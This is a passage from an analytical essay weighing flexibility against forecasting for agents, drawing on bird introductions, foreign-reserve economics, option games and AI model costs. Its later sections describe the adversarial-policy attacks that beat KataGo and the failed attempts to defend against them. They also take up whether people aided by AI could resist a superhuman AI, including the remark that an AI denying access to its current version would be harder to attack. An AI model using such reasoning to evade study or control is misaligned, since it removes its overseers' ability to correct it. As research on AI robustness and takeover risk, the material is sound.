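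General capability therefore helps most when people have been running the wrong experiments or have not used data they already had. It helps least when missing facts can only be gathered slowly. Hoel makes this point about the computer game StarCraft, where a player who thinks a hundred times faster than its opponent does not make the game run a hundred times faster.

The agents in ARC-AGI-3 did have to collect their own evidence, and they did so efficiently. GPT-6 Astra took 51.7% fewer actions than people on average, according to ASCII. But each action gave an immediate answer and used almost no resources. The ciphers needed no experiments, and clients supplied the files for the freelance work. So these tests show little about how well AI systems cope when each experiment takes a month or might cause harm, or when the only way to learn is to make an irreversible commitment, as Charlier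 found with the release of genetically modified organisms.

### Animals in new places

Animals take risks when they learn about a new environment. According to the *cognitive buffer hypothesis*, large brains help animals survive unusual or changing conditions by letting them invent new behaviour instead of relying on evolved responses. This advantage would have to make up for the large amount of energy that brains use.

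People have accidentally tested the hypothesis by releasing animals far from their native ranges. *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments* (Daniel Sol and colleagues, 2005) analysed more than 600 introductions of birds and found that species with large brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. These species also tended to be more innovative, which researchers judge from reports of birds eating new foods or finding food in new ways. *Brain size predicts the success of mammal species introduced into novel environments* (2008) found the same link between brain size and success in more than 400 introductions of mammals. The link held after adjusting for the variety of places each species could live and how much effort people had put into introducing it.

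Amphibians and reptiles mostly fit the pattern too. Joshua Amiel, Reid Tingley and Richard Shine (2011), in *Smart Moves*, found that successful invaders had relatively larger brains in six of seven biogeographic regions, all but Australasia. Fish do not seem to fit it. John Drake (2007) found that establishment in introduced fishes was associated with the number of eggs and parental care, but not with brain size.

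These are correlations between species, and large-brained species differ from others in many ways. In *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds* (2017), Trevor Fristoe, Andrew Iwaniuk and Carlos Botero found that bird populations are more stable in species with relatively large brains, which supports the idea that brains act as a buffer. They also found that large brains had often evolved before birds moved into variable habitats. This is encouraging for the argument about adapting, because it suggests that the birds' abilities developed for some other reason and then turned out to be useful in harsher places.

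Animals can also cope without a large brain. Fristoe and Botero (2019) compared 2,062 bird species and found two kinds in the places with the most variable and unpredictable temperatures. Some had large brains, while others had small brains and relied on large bodies, plentiful food that is hard to digest, and many offspring. The small-brained species survive bad winters, or replace their losses afterwards, without having to work out anything new.

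The evidence on whether larger brains protect mammals from extinction is mixed. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer et al., 2022) found that mammals that died out in roughly the last 115,000 years had smaller brains than comparable survivors. But among living mammals, Eric Abelson (2016) found that species with relatively large brains are more likely to be endangered, especially if their bodies are small. Being clever may help an animal find new food but do little to protect it from habitat loss.

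The comparison with AI is loose. An introduced bird usually faces a new combination of familiar things, because its new home still has seeds, insects and predators. The studies also compare animals whose brains differ somewhat in size, a much smaller difference than the one between a human and a superintelligence. They do support the claim that problem-solving ability helps animals live in places evolution has not prepared them for, though other abilities can substitute for it.

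### Capable agents can also forecast

AI systems have been improving at prediction as well as at adapting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. They had led by 20 points in spring 2025. In September 2026, AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines.

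A capable agent can therefore both predict and adapt. In the example with 100 units, it should commit when it can pick the right state more than three times in four, and otherwise hold its reserve. It can also use forecasts to adapt better, for instance by starting a slow experiment before it is sure it will need the result.

We can't yet tell from the tie how far ahead a machine could predict. If AI systems later beat the professionals by a wide margin, humans were missing a lot that was predictable. If the AI systems stay level with the professionals for years while improving at everything else, both may be close to the limit that AI Impacts describes, at least on questions like these.

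Forecasting tournaments also leave out one of the hardest parts of dealing with the unforeseen, which is thinking of the possible events in the first place. The organisers do this when they write the questions.

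## What does it cost to stay flexible?

An agent that waits for events before choosing a response has to keep its reserve and its abilities ready, sometimes for years. Its *carrying cost* is what it gives up in each period to do so. Money in reserve earns less than money invested in a factory. Stored grain spoils, and unused skills fade. A tool that does many jobs often does each one worse, or at greater expense, than a tool built for that job. People in charge of idle funds may also waste them before anyone needs them.

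The example with 100 units already includes some forgone returns, because an early commitment earns 30 while the holder waits. Suppose that storing and guarding the units also reduces the holder's return by 12, so the reserve is worth 108 instead of 120. Committing is worth the same as before, so break-even foresight falls from 0.75 to 0.65. A one-in-ten chance of losing access to the reserve has the same effect on average, but storage and guarding take the 12 every time, even when the holder goes on to find a perfect response.

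The cost of staying flexible grows with the length of the wait. Suppose the cost is 12 a year, and each year there is a probability h that the state becomes known. The wait then lasts 1/h years on average and costs 12/h. If h is 0.25, the average cost is 48 and the reserve is worth 72, barely more than the 70 the agent would get by committing at random. If h is 0.1, the average cost is 120, which uses up the whole payoff. The comparison is still too favorable to the reserve, because an early investment would probably go on earning during a longer wait.

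### Ageing hardware and idle cash

A stored computer chip hardly wears out, but it loses value as better chips appear. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) cites measurements of the energy that large language models use per token, which is a word or part of one. A model running on older chips used 3 to 4 joules per token, and a slightly larger one on newer chips used 0.39. Someone who had saved the old chips for an emergency would therefore pay roughly eight to ten times as much for electricity to produce the same amount of text, although some of the improvement came from software.

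Hardware can also gain value in storage. Memory prices rose steeply in 2026, so anyone who had stocked up beforehand profited. But buying for that reason requires forecasting the shortage, and the reserve was supposed to make such forecasts unnecessary.

*Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) describes a different problem with idle money. *Free cash flow* is the cash a company has left after funding every project that is worth more than it costs. Shareholders would be better off if the company returned this cash to them. But managers gain power, and often higher pay, when their company grows, so they have a reason to keep the cash and spend it on growth.

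Jensen's main example is the American oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and then oil consumption began to fall. The companies had plenty of cash and too much capacity, but they kept spending heavily on exploration. Estimates of the present value of the industry's returns ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents per dollar spent. Some companies also bought unrelated businesses. Mobil bought the retailer Marcor, and Exxon bought Vydec, which made office equipment.

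If the managers of the 100-unit reserve put 40 units into ventures that returned only 30, they would have 90 units left, which convert into 108. This loss is as large as the loss from storage.

Jensen's remedy is debt. A company borrows, hands the money to its shareholders, and must then pay interest out of its future cash or face bankruptcy. This commitment stops managers from wasting the reserve because it takes away most of their freedom to use it. Jensen thinks debt suits companies with a lot of cash and few good projects, and matters less for fast-growing ones that have no cash to spare.

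The conflict arises only when the people who control the money want something different from the people who own it. A single agent holding its own reserve would avoid this conflict, but a government or a large company would not.

### What countries pay for foreign reserves

Countries hold foreign reserves, mostly safe securities such as short-term US government debt, so that they can still pay for imports and repay loans if foreign lenders suddenly pull out. Economists have measured the cost of holding these reserves unusually well.

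Developing countries' foreign exchange reserves rose from 6–8% of GDP in the 1970s and 1980s to almost 30% in 2004, or about eight months of imports. *The Social Cost of Foreign Exchange Reserves* (Rodrik, 2006) estimates the cost of reserves beyond the three months' worth of imports that central banks had traditionally held for trade. If a private firm borrows $1 million abroad for a few months and the central bank buys $1 million of US securities to match, the country as a whole has borrowed at the firm's interest rate and lent at the lower US rate. It loses the difference every year and has no extra money to invest.

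Banks do not publish what they charge such firms, so Rodrik tried differences of 3, 5 and 7 percentage points. Five of the eight months of imports come to about 19% of GDP, and 5% of that is 0.9% of GDP, which agrees with Rodrik's middle estimate of close to 1% a year. That is several times what Mexico spent on Progresa, its best-known anti-poverty programme.

Rodrik still judged the price fair. Earlier work had found that a country with enough reserves to cover its short-term foreign debt was 10 percentage points less likely, in any given year, to suffer a sharp reversal of lending. If such a crisis costs 10% of GDP, the protection is worth 10% of 10%, or 1% of GDP a year, and a government that dislikes risk should pay somewhat more.

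But Rodrik thought countries could have been just as safe at a lower cost by borrowing less short-term money. Instead, short-term debt in the main emerging economies rose from 5.4% of GDP in 1990 to 6.1% in 2004. Any agent that owes less needs a smaller reserve to stay flexible.

Olivier Jeanne (2007), in *International Reserves in Emerging Market Countries*, worked out how large the reserve should be. The country in Jeanne's model chooses its reserves R to minimise

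loss = δR + π · f(R)

Here δ is the yearly cost of holding each unit, π is the yearly probability of a crisis, and f(R) is the damage a crisis does, which shrinks as reserves grow. If reserves soften a crisis but do not make one less likely, the best amount is

R = L + ΔY − [1 − (1 + δ/π)^(−1/σ)]

L is the amount of foreign lending that disappears in a crisis and ΔY is the lost output, both as shares of GDP. The symbol σ measures how strongly the country dislikes risk. Jeanne's main case sets L, ΔY and π at 10%, δ at 3% and σ at 2. The term in square brackets is then 12.3%, so the best reserve is 20 − 12.3 = 7.7% of GDP.

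Using separate crisis probabilities for each country, Jeanne found that Latin American countries held about the right amount in 2000, $145 billion against a recommended $153 billion. Asian countries held $406 billion against a recommended $24 billion, and then added much more. By 2005 the additional reserves were costing them about 1% of their 2000 GDP a year, and had made a currency crisis only 1.7 percentage points less likely. Holding these additional reserves would be worthwhile only if a crisis cost more than 60% of a year's GDP, about six times Jeanne's estimate.

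Jeanne acknowledges that a severe banking crisis might cost that much, but suggests the reserves were mainly a by-product of trade surpluses. If so, the Asian totals are a poor guide to what countries would willingly pay for flexibility.

The cost per unit is uncertain too. Jeanne estimated the average yearly cost of the same reserves in three ways and got 0.32%, 0.93% and 1.06% of GDP. The lowest estimate compares the return on reserves only with the return on long-term US debt. The highest adds the extra interest that emerging countries pay on their own debt. Jeanne thinks this overstates the cost, because part of that interest compensates lenders for the risk of not being repaid in full.

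Levy Yeyati and Gómez (2019), in *The Cost of Holding Foreign Exchange Reserves*, argue that most estimates of this cost leave out two benefits. One is that reserves reassure lenders, who then charge less interest on all of a country's debt. In their data, extra reserves worth 1% of GDP cut the premium that a government pays over US rates by about 1.7% of its level, while the same amount of extra debt raised it by about 0.7%. Suppose a government with debts of 50% of GDP pays a premium of 4 percentage points. If it borrows 1% of GDP to buy reserves, the premium on the new debt costs it 0.04% of GDP a year. But the two effects together lower the premium on all its debt by about 0.04 points, which saves 0.02% of GDP a year, or about half of that cost.

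The other benefit is that many central banks tend to buy dollars at a low price and sell them at a high one. They buy when their own currency is strong and sell when it is weak, to smooth out swings in the exchange rate. Levy Yeyati and Gómez studied six countries from 2005 to 2017. Interest cost these countries 0.59% of GDP a year on average, but they gained 0.35% from exchange rates, leaving a net cost of 0.24%. The usual method of calculating the cost gave 0.38%.

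Results differed a lot between countries. Mexico made a small profit, while Brazil's net cost was 0.50% of GDP, higher than the estimate from the usual method. The gains also depend on the currency falling back after it rises. A central bank that buys dollars during a permanent rise loses money, so it has to judge whether a rise will last.

### Brains and flexible bodies

An ability can also take a lot of energy to maintain. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that the adult human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses 20–25% of its resting energy. A person who burns 1,500 kilocalories a day at rest therefore uses 300 to 375 of them on the brain. The brain's share of resting energy is about 8% in monkeys and apes, 3–4% in most mammals, and about 87% in human newborns.

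Much of the brain's energy goes to activity that moves no muscles, such as maintaining plans and predictions, according to *Neuroscience of Behavior*. The brain therefore uses energy on uneventful days too.

A larger brain seems to leave some animals with a smaller gut. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity*, studied guppies bred for brain size, and the larger-brained lines had smaller guts. *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* found the same pattern across the cichlids of Lake Tanganyika, where larger brains also went with larger eggs and more parental care. But the large-brained guppies digested food as efficiently as the others, so a smaller gut may not be much of a handicap.

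Bodies can be flexible without a large brain. *Phenotypic plasticity* is the ability of one set of genes to produce different bodies or behaviour in different conditions. *How important is hidden phenotypic plasticity* separates the cost of keeping this ability, which requires senses and machinery, from the cost of using it to remodel the body. Similarly, someone who keeps money in reserve forgoes interest and may pay a fee to convert it.

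The soil worm *Pristionchus pacificus* can grow either a narrow mouth for eating bacteria or a wide, toothed one for eating other worms. In Kalirad and Sommer's *Spatial and temporal heterogeneity alter the cost of plasticity in Pristionchus pacificus* (2024), a flexible strain laid fewer eggs on a diet that made it grow the wide mouth than on another diet. A strain that always grows the wide mouth laid more eggs on the first diet than on the second, as expected if switching reduces fertility. In simulations based on these measurements, variation in food between places and over time reduced the disadvantage of flexibility.

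Most experiments have found that flexibility has little or no cost. In *Phenotypic Plasticity in Arabidopsis thaliana Is Fitness-Neutral, and Costs Are Lacking*, Shamsid-Deen and Whitney (2026) grew 1,008 thale cress plants from 21 lineages, with and without fertiliser, competing grass and caterpillars. The more flexible lineages produced no fewer seeds. They also cite an analysis of 536 estimates in which costs of flexibility were no more common than costs of staying the same. *Phenotypic plasticity is broadly adaptive across an elevation gradient* describes a field experiment in which monkeyflowers with flexible leaf shapes even did better than those with fixed ones, at both high and low elevation.

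The costs of flexibility may be real but hard to see. De Lisle and Rowe (2023) point out in *Condition dependence and the paradox of missing plasticity costs* that a healthy organism can be flexible and still have many offspring. Suppose a flexible response reduces a plant's output by 10 seeds, but only plants in good condition develop it, and good condition adds 30 seeds. The flexible plants will produce 20 more seeds than the rest, which hides the cost of flexibility. Experiments have found costs more often in stressful environments. If that pattern holds for other kinds of agent, flexibility would cost the most when resources are short.

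### General and specialised AI models

A fixed organism may also fit its one environment better than a flexible organism, according to *Characterization, costs, cues and future perspectives of phenotypic plasticity*. AI developers face a similar choice between a general model and a small one trained for a single job.

*Exstill* (2026), which describes a new processor for running AI models, notes that the largest general models have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to be ready for any request. It cites an estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion.

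On a narrow task, a small specialized model may do as well as a general one. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) tested how well models detect anxiety in social media posts. A model with 3 billion parameters, tuned for the task, scored 0.812. Two general models scored on either side of it without any tuning, GPT-5.6 Luna at 0.806 and Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.846.

The price gap between small tuned systems and larger general models can be much smaller than their difference in size suggests. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) compared the cost of one medical diagnosis with a small tuned system to the cost with two general models.

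| System | Cost per case | Cost of 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Small tuned system | $0.0072 | $72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $0.0110 | $110 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.0128 | $128 |

The general models cost 53% and 78% more. The paper calls the difference material, but for a hospital with 10,000 cases it is at most $56 a year, too little to pay an engineer for an hour or two of tuning the specialist.

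Developers also have to build a new specialist for each job. *Multimodality as Supervision* (2026), which trains vision models for particular places, finds that a specialist becomes cheaper than a generalist only after enough use. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes the same tradeoff for language models. Training a specialist with 1 billion parameters costs more than adapting a general model with 3 billion, but the specialist costs less to run.

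Suppose a specialist model costs $9,000 to build and $0.001 per request, while a general model costs $0.01 per request. The specialist pays for itself after a million requests. But for a job nobody has foreseen, no specialist exists yet, and nobody knows whether there will be a million requests or ten. Specialists built for other jobs may not help. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), for example, found that small tuned models could rival general ones at identifying relationships between the people and things in a text, but it did not test the small models outside their own subject.

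An agent can use both small models and a large general one. *Exstill* also cites an estimate that small models could handle 40–70% of the requests that three systems of AI agents now send to large models. If a small model costs a tenth as much, sending it those requests would cut the average cost per request by 36–63%, and the general model would still be available for unusual ones. Storing an unused model also costs almost nothing, whereas a brain needs energy every day.

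### How large should a reserve be?

An agent can usually work out what its reserve costs each year, but the benefit depends on events it may not have anticipated. Even for a familiar kind of crisis with decades of data, Jeanne's formula gives very different answers when the assumptions change. The Uruguay row below shows the formula's result for the 2002 fall in foreign lending to the country, and the other rows show Jeanne's own results.

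| Assumption | Best reserve, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main case | 7.7 |
| Yearly chance of a crisis below 5%, instead of 10% | 0 |
| Yearly chance of a crisis of 20% | 13.3 |
| Much stronger dislike of risk (σ = 8) | 16.8 |
| Reserves also make a crisis less likely | up to 23 |
| Lending falls by 26% of GDP, as in Uruguay | 23.7 |

The agent can't use the formula for an event nobody has thought of, because it has no values for π, L or ΔY. Simple rules, such as holding enough to cover three months of imports or all debts due within a year, avoid this problem by ignoring both the probability of a crisis and the cost of the reserve. They are easy to follow, but the amounts they give may not be close to the best.

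An agent that has had five nasty surprises in twenty years can guess that the chance of another is about 0.25 a year, without knowing what it will be. This is still a forecast, though an easier one than naming the event. A small error in it can change which choice is better. In the example with a yearly cost of 12, the reserve is worth 72 if the chance is 0.25, so holding it is better, but 60 if the chance is 0.2, so committing at random is better. Past surprises also reveal little about the size of the next one, which may be far larger than any before it.

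The benefit of flexibility is hard to calculate even when the opportunity is known in advance. *Investment Under Uncertainty and the Value of Real and Financial Flexibility* (Bolton, Wang and Yang, 2014) models a firm that can wait to invest and must pay extra to raise outside money. Being free to choose how to finance the investment is worth most when the prospect is middling, because the firm will probably never invest if the prospect is poor, and paying extra for outside money hardly matters if it is excellent. The firm therefore has to know roughly how good its future opportunities will be to decide how much cash to keep in reserve. The model assumes that holding cash costs nothing, so it leaves out the reason for keeping the reserve small.

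### Does flexibility pay for itself?

Defenders of adapting can reply that general capability is useful every day. A person uses the same brain to do an ordinary job and to deal with a flood, and a company can use a general AI model for routine work until something unexpected happens. Being ready for surprises then costs only the difference in price between the general model and the cheaper specialized models that could have done the routine work. That difference is less than a cent per case at the prices for medical diagnosis, and readiness costs nothing if the general model does the routine work better.

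This is a good reply for capability but only a partial one for reserves, because a resource in use is not uncommitted. Computing power comes closest to an exception, since the owner of a data centre can rent out its chips and take them back in an emergency. Suppose that renting out the 100 units recovers 9 of the 12 in carrying cost. The reserve is then worth 120 − 3 = 117, and break-even foresight is 0.725. But if one time in twenty the owner cannot get the units back in time, the reserve is worth 0.95 × 120 − 3 = 111, and break-even foresight falls to 0.675.

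Jeanne describes how some governments moved part of their foreign reserves into funds that buy shares and other long-term assets. These assets earn more, but they are harder to sell quickly, and their prices may be low when the government needs cash. Cash helped firms through the COVID-19 shock because they could spend it at once, but it had earned them little beforehand.

General capability can also reduce the reserve the agent needs. The clever investigator of the contaminated cooking oil could manage with about a hundredth of the budget that testing every barrel might take, but still needed money for ten tests when the problem appeared.

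## What happens when rivals can adapt too?

In the example with 100 units, the holder gets 120 whatever anyone else does. In a contest, a rival may reach the opportunity first, and then a reserve yields less even if its holder finds a perfect response.

The computer company Digital designed a fast microprocessor, the Alpha, but in 1990 it put off selling it because nobody knew which product standard would prevail. According to Smit and Trigeorgis, in *Quantifying the Strategic Option Value of Technology Investments*, the Alpha was three to four times as powerful as Intel's Pentium. Intel's chip still became the standard and took 80% of the market, and Digital retreated.

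### Waiting when someone else can move first

Economists call the right to invest later an *option*, because its owner may invest but doesn't have to. Since the 1990s they have combined the theory of options with game theory in models called *option games*.

In one of Smit and Trigeorgis's examples, a firm has a one-year licence to build a plant. The plant costs $80 million and would be worth $100 million today, so building now gains $20 million. In a year the plant will be worth either $180 million or $60 million. If the firm waits, it can build in the good case and gain $100 million, or drop the project in the bad one. With a risk-adjusted weight of 0.4 on the good case and an interest rate of 8%, waiting is worth 0.4 × 100 / 1.08 = $37 million. This is more than the gain from building now, so a firm that owns the licence alone should wait.

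Now suppose two firms can both build the plant, and they share the gain equally if they build at the same time. A firm that builds alone gets the whole 20, and its rival gets nothing.

| | Firm B waits | Firm B builds now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A waits | 18.5 each | A gets 0, B gets 20 |
| Firm A builds now | A gets 20, B gets 0 | 10 each |

Firm A does better by building now whatever B does. It gets 20 rather than 18.5 if B waits, and 10 rather than 0 if B builds. The same is true of B, so both build and get 10 each. They would have had 18.5 each if they could have trusted each other to wait.

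Here 18.5 is only slightly less than 20. If waiting were worth more than 40 to a sole owner, half of it would be more than 20, and neither firm would gain by jumping in while the other waited. Each would still rush if it expected the other to rush. More uncertainty makes waiting more valuable, so it can make rivals more patient. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* (Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues, 2010) describes a similar result for firms already in a market, which are more likely to hold off together without a formal agreement when their income is very volatile.

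Other models let firms invest at any moment, and these give a rule for how long to wait. A sole owner should invest once the project is worth β/(β − 1) times its cost. If the project's value has no upward or downward trend,

β = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

where r is the interest rate and σ measures how much the value moves in a year. With r at 4% and σ at 20%, β is 2, so the owner should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. With σ at 40%, it should wait until the project is worth about 3.7 times its cost.

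In *Option Exercise Games*, Grenadier (2002) modeled several firms that can each keep adding capacity. He found that competition "drastically erodes" the value of waiting, so the firms invest when a project is worth barely more than it costs.

The firms in Grenadier's model fix their plans in advance and do not react to what the others build. Kerry Back and Dirk Paulsen objected in 2009 that such plans are not credible, because a firm whose rival suddenly expanded would want to change its own plan. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (Steg, 2024) therefore analyzes two firms that do react to each other. If both follow a simple rule, such as investing whenever the price rises above a fixed level, they fall into a "preemption trap" and only cover their costs. But they can also follow rules under which any extra investment by one firm leads the other to invest more too, so that neither gains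 by rushing and waiting keeps some of its value.

Adding a rival can delay the first entry into a new market. When two firms can enter, each wants to do so just before the other, which pushes the first entry earlier until going first is worth no more than going second. With three firms, the first entry comes later than with two, though still earlier than if a firm had no rivals. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues explain that the second firm has a reason to hurry when a third is coming, which shortens the time the first would have the market to itself and makes entering early worth less to it.

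### Three rivals who guess

In the example with 100 units, suppose that a rival who has already committed to the state that occurs takes the prize, so converting afterwards yields 60 instead of 120. Committing to one state still yields 150 if that state occurs and 30 if it doesn't, even if a rival chose the same state.

| Rivals, each committed to a different state | Chance that one of them is right | Value of holding | Break-even foresight |
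|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 120 | 0.75 |
| One | 1/3 | 100 | 0.58 |
| Two | 2/3 | 80 | 0.42 |
| Three | 1 | 60 | 0.25 |

If three rivals each bet on a different state, one of them is certain to be early, even though none of them can forecast. The other two lose their bets, but the holder still has to compete with the early one. The holder then gets 60, while an agent that commits at random gets 70 on average.

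The gap between 70 and 60 is small, and it disappears if agents that bet on the same state have to share the payoff. If sharing reduces the payoff of a correct bet from 150 to 120, committing at random is worth 60, the same as holding.

Three rivals who knew they were guessing would not all commit. If two of them had bet on A and B, the third would get 70 by betting on C but 80 by holding. All three will commit only if they have some confidence in their guesses, but that confidence doesn't have to be justified. If each is 80% sure of a different state, all three will commit, even though at least two of them are wrong. Waiting is therefore a bad strategy against many overconfident rivals.

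An agent with a reserve is safest when there are far more possible states than rivals. Break-even foresight is 0.75 − 0.5c, where c is the share of states that some rival has bet on. With a hundred equally likely states and three rivals, holding is worth 118.2, so the rivals hardly matter. Events that nobody has thought of also favour the holder, because few people will have bet on them, though somebody may have what is needed by accident, like the person who owned a sack of flour when the bank closed.

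### When nobody wants to go first

Going second can also be an advantage. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022), in *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, give the example of the ulcer drug Zantac, which succeeded in a market that another company had opened. They model two identical firms that can enter a new market. The first to enter pays more, because the second can learn from its mistakes. The second then follows immediately and takes half the market.

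Both firms therefore wait, each hoping the other will enter first, as in a war of attrition. Once the market is large enough, each enters at a random time. Its yearly rate of entry equals the income it gives up by waiting, after interest on the entry cost, divided by what it would save by entering second. If that income is 2 a year and the saving is 10, each firm's rate is 0.2, so the first entry takes two and a half years on average, and neither firm earns anything in the meantime. Dai and colleagues find that this delay also destroys much of the value of the option to enter.

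Either kind of competition can therefore make waiting worth less, by causing too much haste or too much delay. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, Weeds (1999) modeled two firms deciding when to start rival research projects. She found that either one firm invests before its rival and the value of waiting falls, or both invest later than a single firm would. In *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026), players earn more while they wait but whoever moves last is penalized, so a player can gain by moving late as long as another player moves later.

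An agent that relies on adapting usually moves second, so it matters whether it can learn from those who went first. Smit and Trigeorgis assume that a pioneer captures two-thirds of the market if it can keep its research results to itself, and half if they spread. In the 100-unit example, a holder that could copy the early rival perfectly might still get 120, leaving break-even foresight at 0.75, while a holder that faced a patent would get less.

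### Opponents who look for weak points

So far the rivals have wanted the same prize but couldn't influence which state occurs. An opponent who can choose the state will look for the one the agent handles worst.

Suppose there are a hundred possible states and the holder has a good response, worth 120, to 99 of them. If the states are equally likely, it gets 118.8 on average. If an opponent finds the hundredth state and can bring it about, the holder gets nothing. An agent's average performance can therefore be a poor guide to how it will do against someone trying to beat it.

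The same reasoning favours flexibility if the agent has no such gap. An opponent who can see that an agent has committed to state A will bring about B or C, and the agent gets 30. A flexible agent with a response to every state still gets 120. A committed agent can protect itself only by keeping its choice secret, and if it chose at random, it then gets 70 on average. So an agent that faces an opponent has more reason to stay flexible than one that faces only chance events like the weather, but also more reason to worry about states it has never considered.

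The best evidence on how easy such gaps are to find comes from Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Go programs usually learn by playing themselves, but these learned by playing a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies.

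The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo that stopped this trick, and trained a second attacker. The second attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly rates as safe, and then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, and sometimes until the move before it.

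KataGo lost to the ring attack less often when it looked further ahead, but it still lost most games. The attack won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. The attack won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The attacker loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from its games and used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that a human professional would almost never lose with.

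KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that contained such rings. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a version that examined only 32 positions per move. After more training, the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried harder to fix the problem. Go should be a good place to do this, because the programs are far better than humans, each turn allows only a limited number of moves, and the game is adversarial by design. The researchers tested later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more of these positions. They also ran nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo learned to beat the attacker, and built a new Go program on a transformer, a different type of neural network.

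| Program | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, after training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program based on a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

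The win rates don't show a clean trend, because the researchers trained some attackers more than others. The attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% of games at 65,536 positions per move, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. Another attacker made the same version give up two stones for no reason, then used the rule against repeating a position to stop it from recovering. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 positions per move.

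The nine-round experiment is the most relevant here because KataGo could adapt to each attack. Each new version learned to beat all the earlier attackers. But Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh attacker with less than 5% of the computing power the defended program had used, and it won 81% of games at 512 positions per move. At 4,096 positions it won only 4%, so the defence had made attacking harder.

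Defending against any one known attack takes little computation. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, so a defender with a lot of computing power might eventually close the gap. But KataGo's developer pointed out in a LessWrong comment on *Beyond the Board* that some of the newer attacks were still ring attacks. Human players who have seen a few examples can easily avoid all ring attacks. KataGo learned to respond to the versions it had trained on without learning the general idea.

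The attacks on KataGo show that a weaker player can beat a much stronger one by searching for its gaps, which would help humans against a superhuman AI. But the attackers needed a copy of KataGo that did not change while they practised. People might have a copy of an AI they were fighting if they had built it, but an AI that could keep learning, or that denied them access to its current version, would be a harder target.

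An AI would also have trouble practising on a copy of a person. AI Impacts argues that chaos in the brain would make a simulated person diverge from the real one within about a second. This gives individual people some protection, but banks, power companies and governments run on software that an attacker can copy and test as often as it likes.

### Humans aided by AI

A superhuman AI might face people who have very good AI of their own. Barak and Edelman centred their case on this in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022). They accepted that AI would surpass humans in many technical and creative fields and might one day pursue long-term plans, but they doubted that such an AI would beat humans helped by other AI systems.

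Barak and Edelman's argument depends on the difference between short-term and long-term goals. An engineer who designs a bridge or writes software has a short-term goal in their sense, because other people can judge the result on its merits. A chief executive who sets a company's strategy for the next ten years has a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. They compare two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and another run entirely by AI. They argue that humans would lose control only if AI systems with long-term goals were much more useful than systems with short-term goals in several important fields.

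They think this is unlikely, mainly because intelligence helps less the further ahead one plans. Beyond some point, as with the weather, a sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. If company strategy is like this, an AI chief executive has only a small advantage over a human who uses AI to simulate the effects of each decision.

Barak and Edelman support this with Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests, which Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues had gathered. They expected jobs with longer planning horizons to go to people with lower scores.

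| Occupation | Score, in standard deviations above average | Yearly earnings, thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 | 513 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
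| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

If this sort of ability were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average. But the heads of large companies score lower than doctors, though they earn three times as much.

AI Impacts replied that the data would look the same if leaders also needed other qualities, such as charisma. Suppose a board picks the best of 1,000 candidates by adding up four unrelated qualities, one of which is intelligence. The winner will be about 1.6 standard deviations above average in each, well short of three, even though intelligence counts as much as the others. The chief executives' scores also rise with company size, the opposite of what one would expect if intelligence stopped mattering at the top. And the table compares people who differ by less than one standard deviation,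 so it is weak evidence about the effect of a much larger difference.

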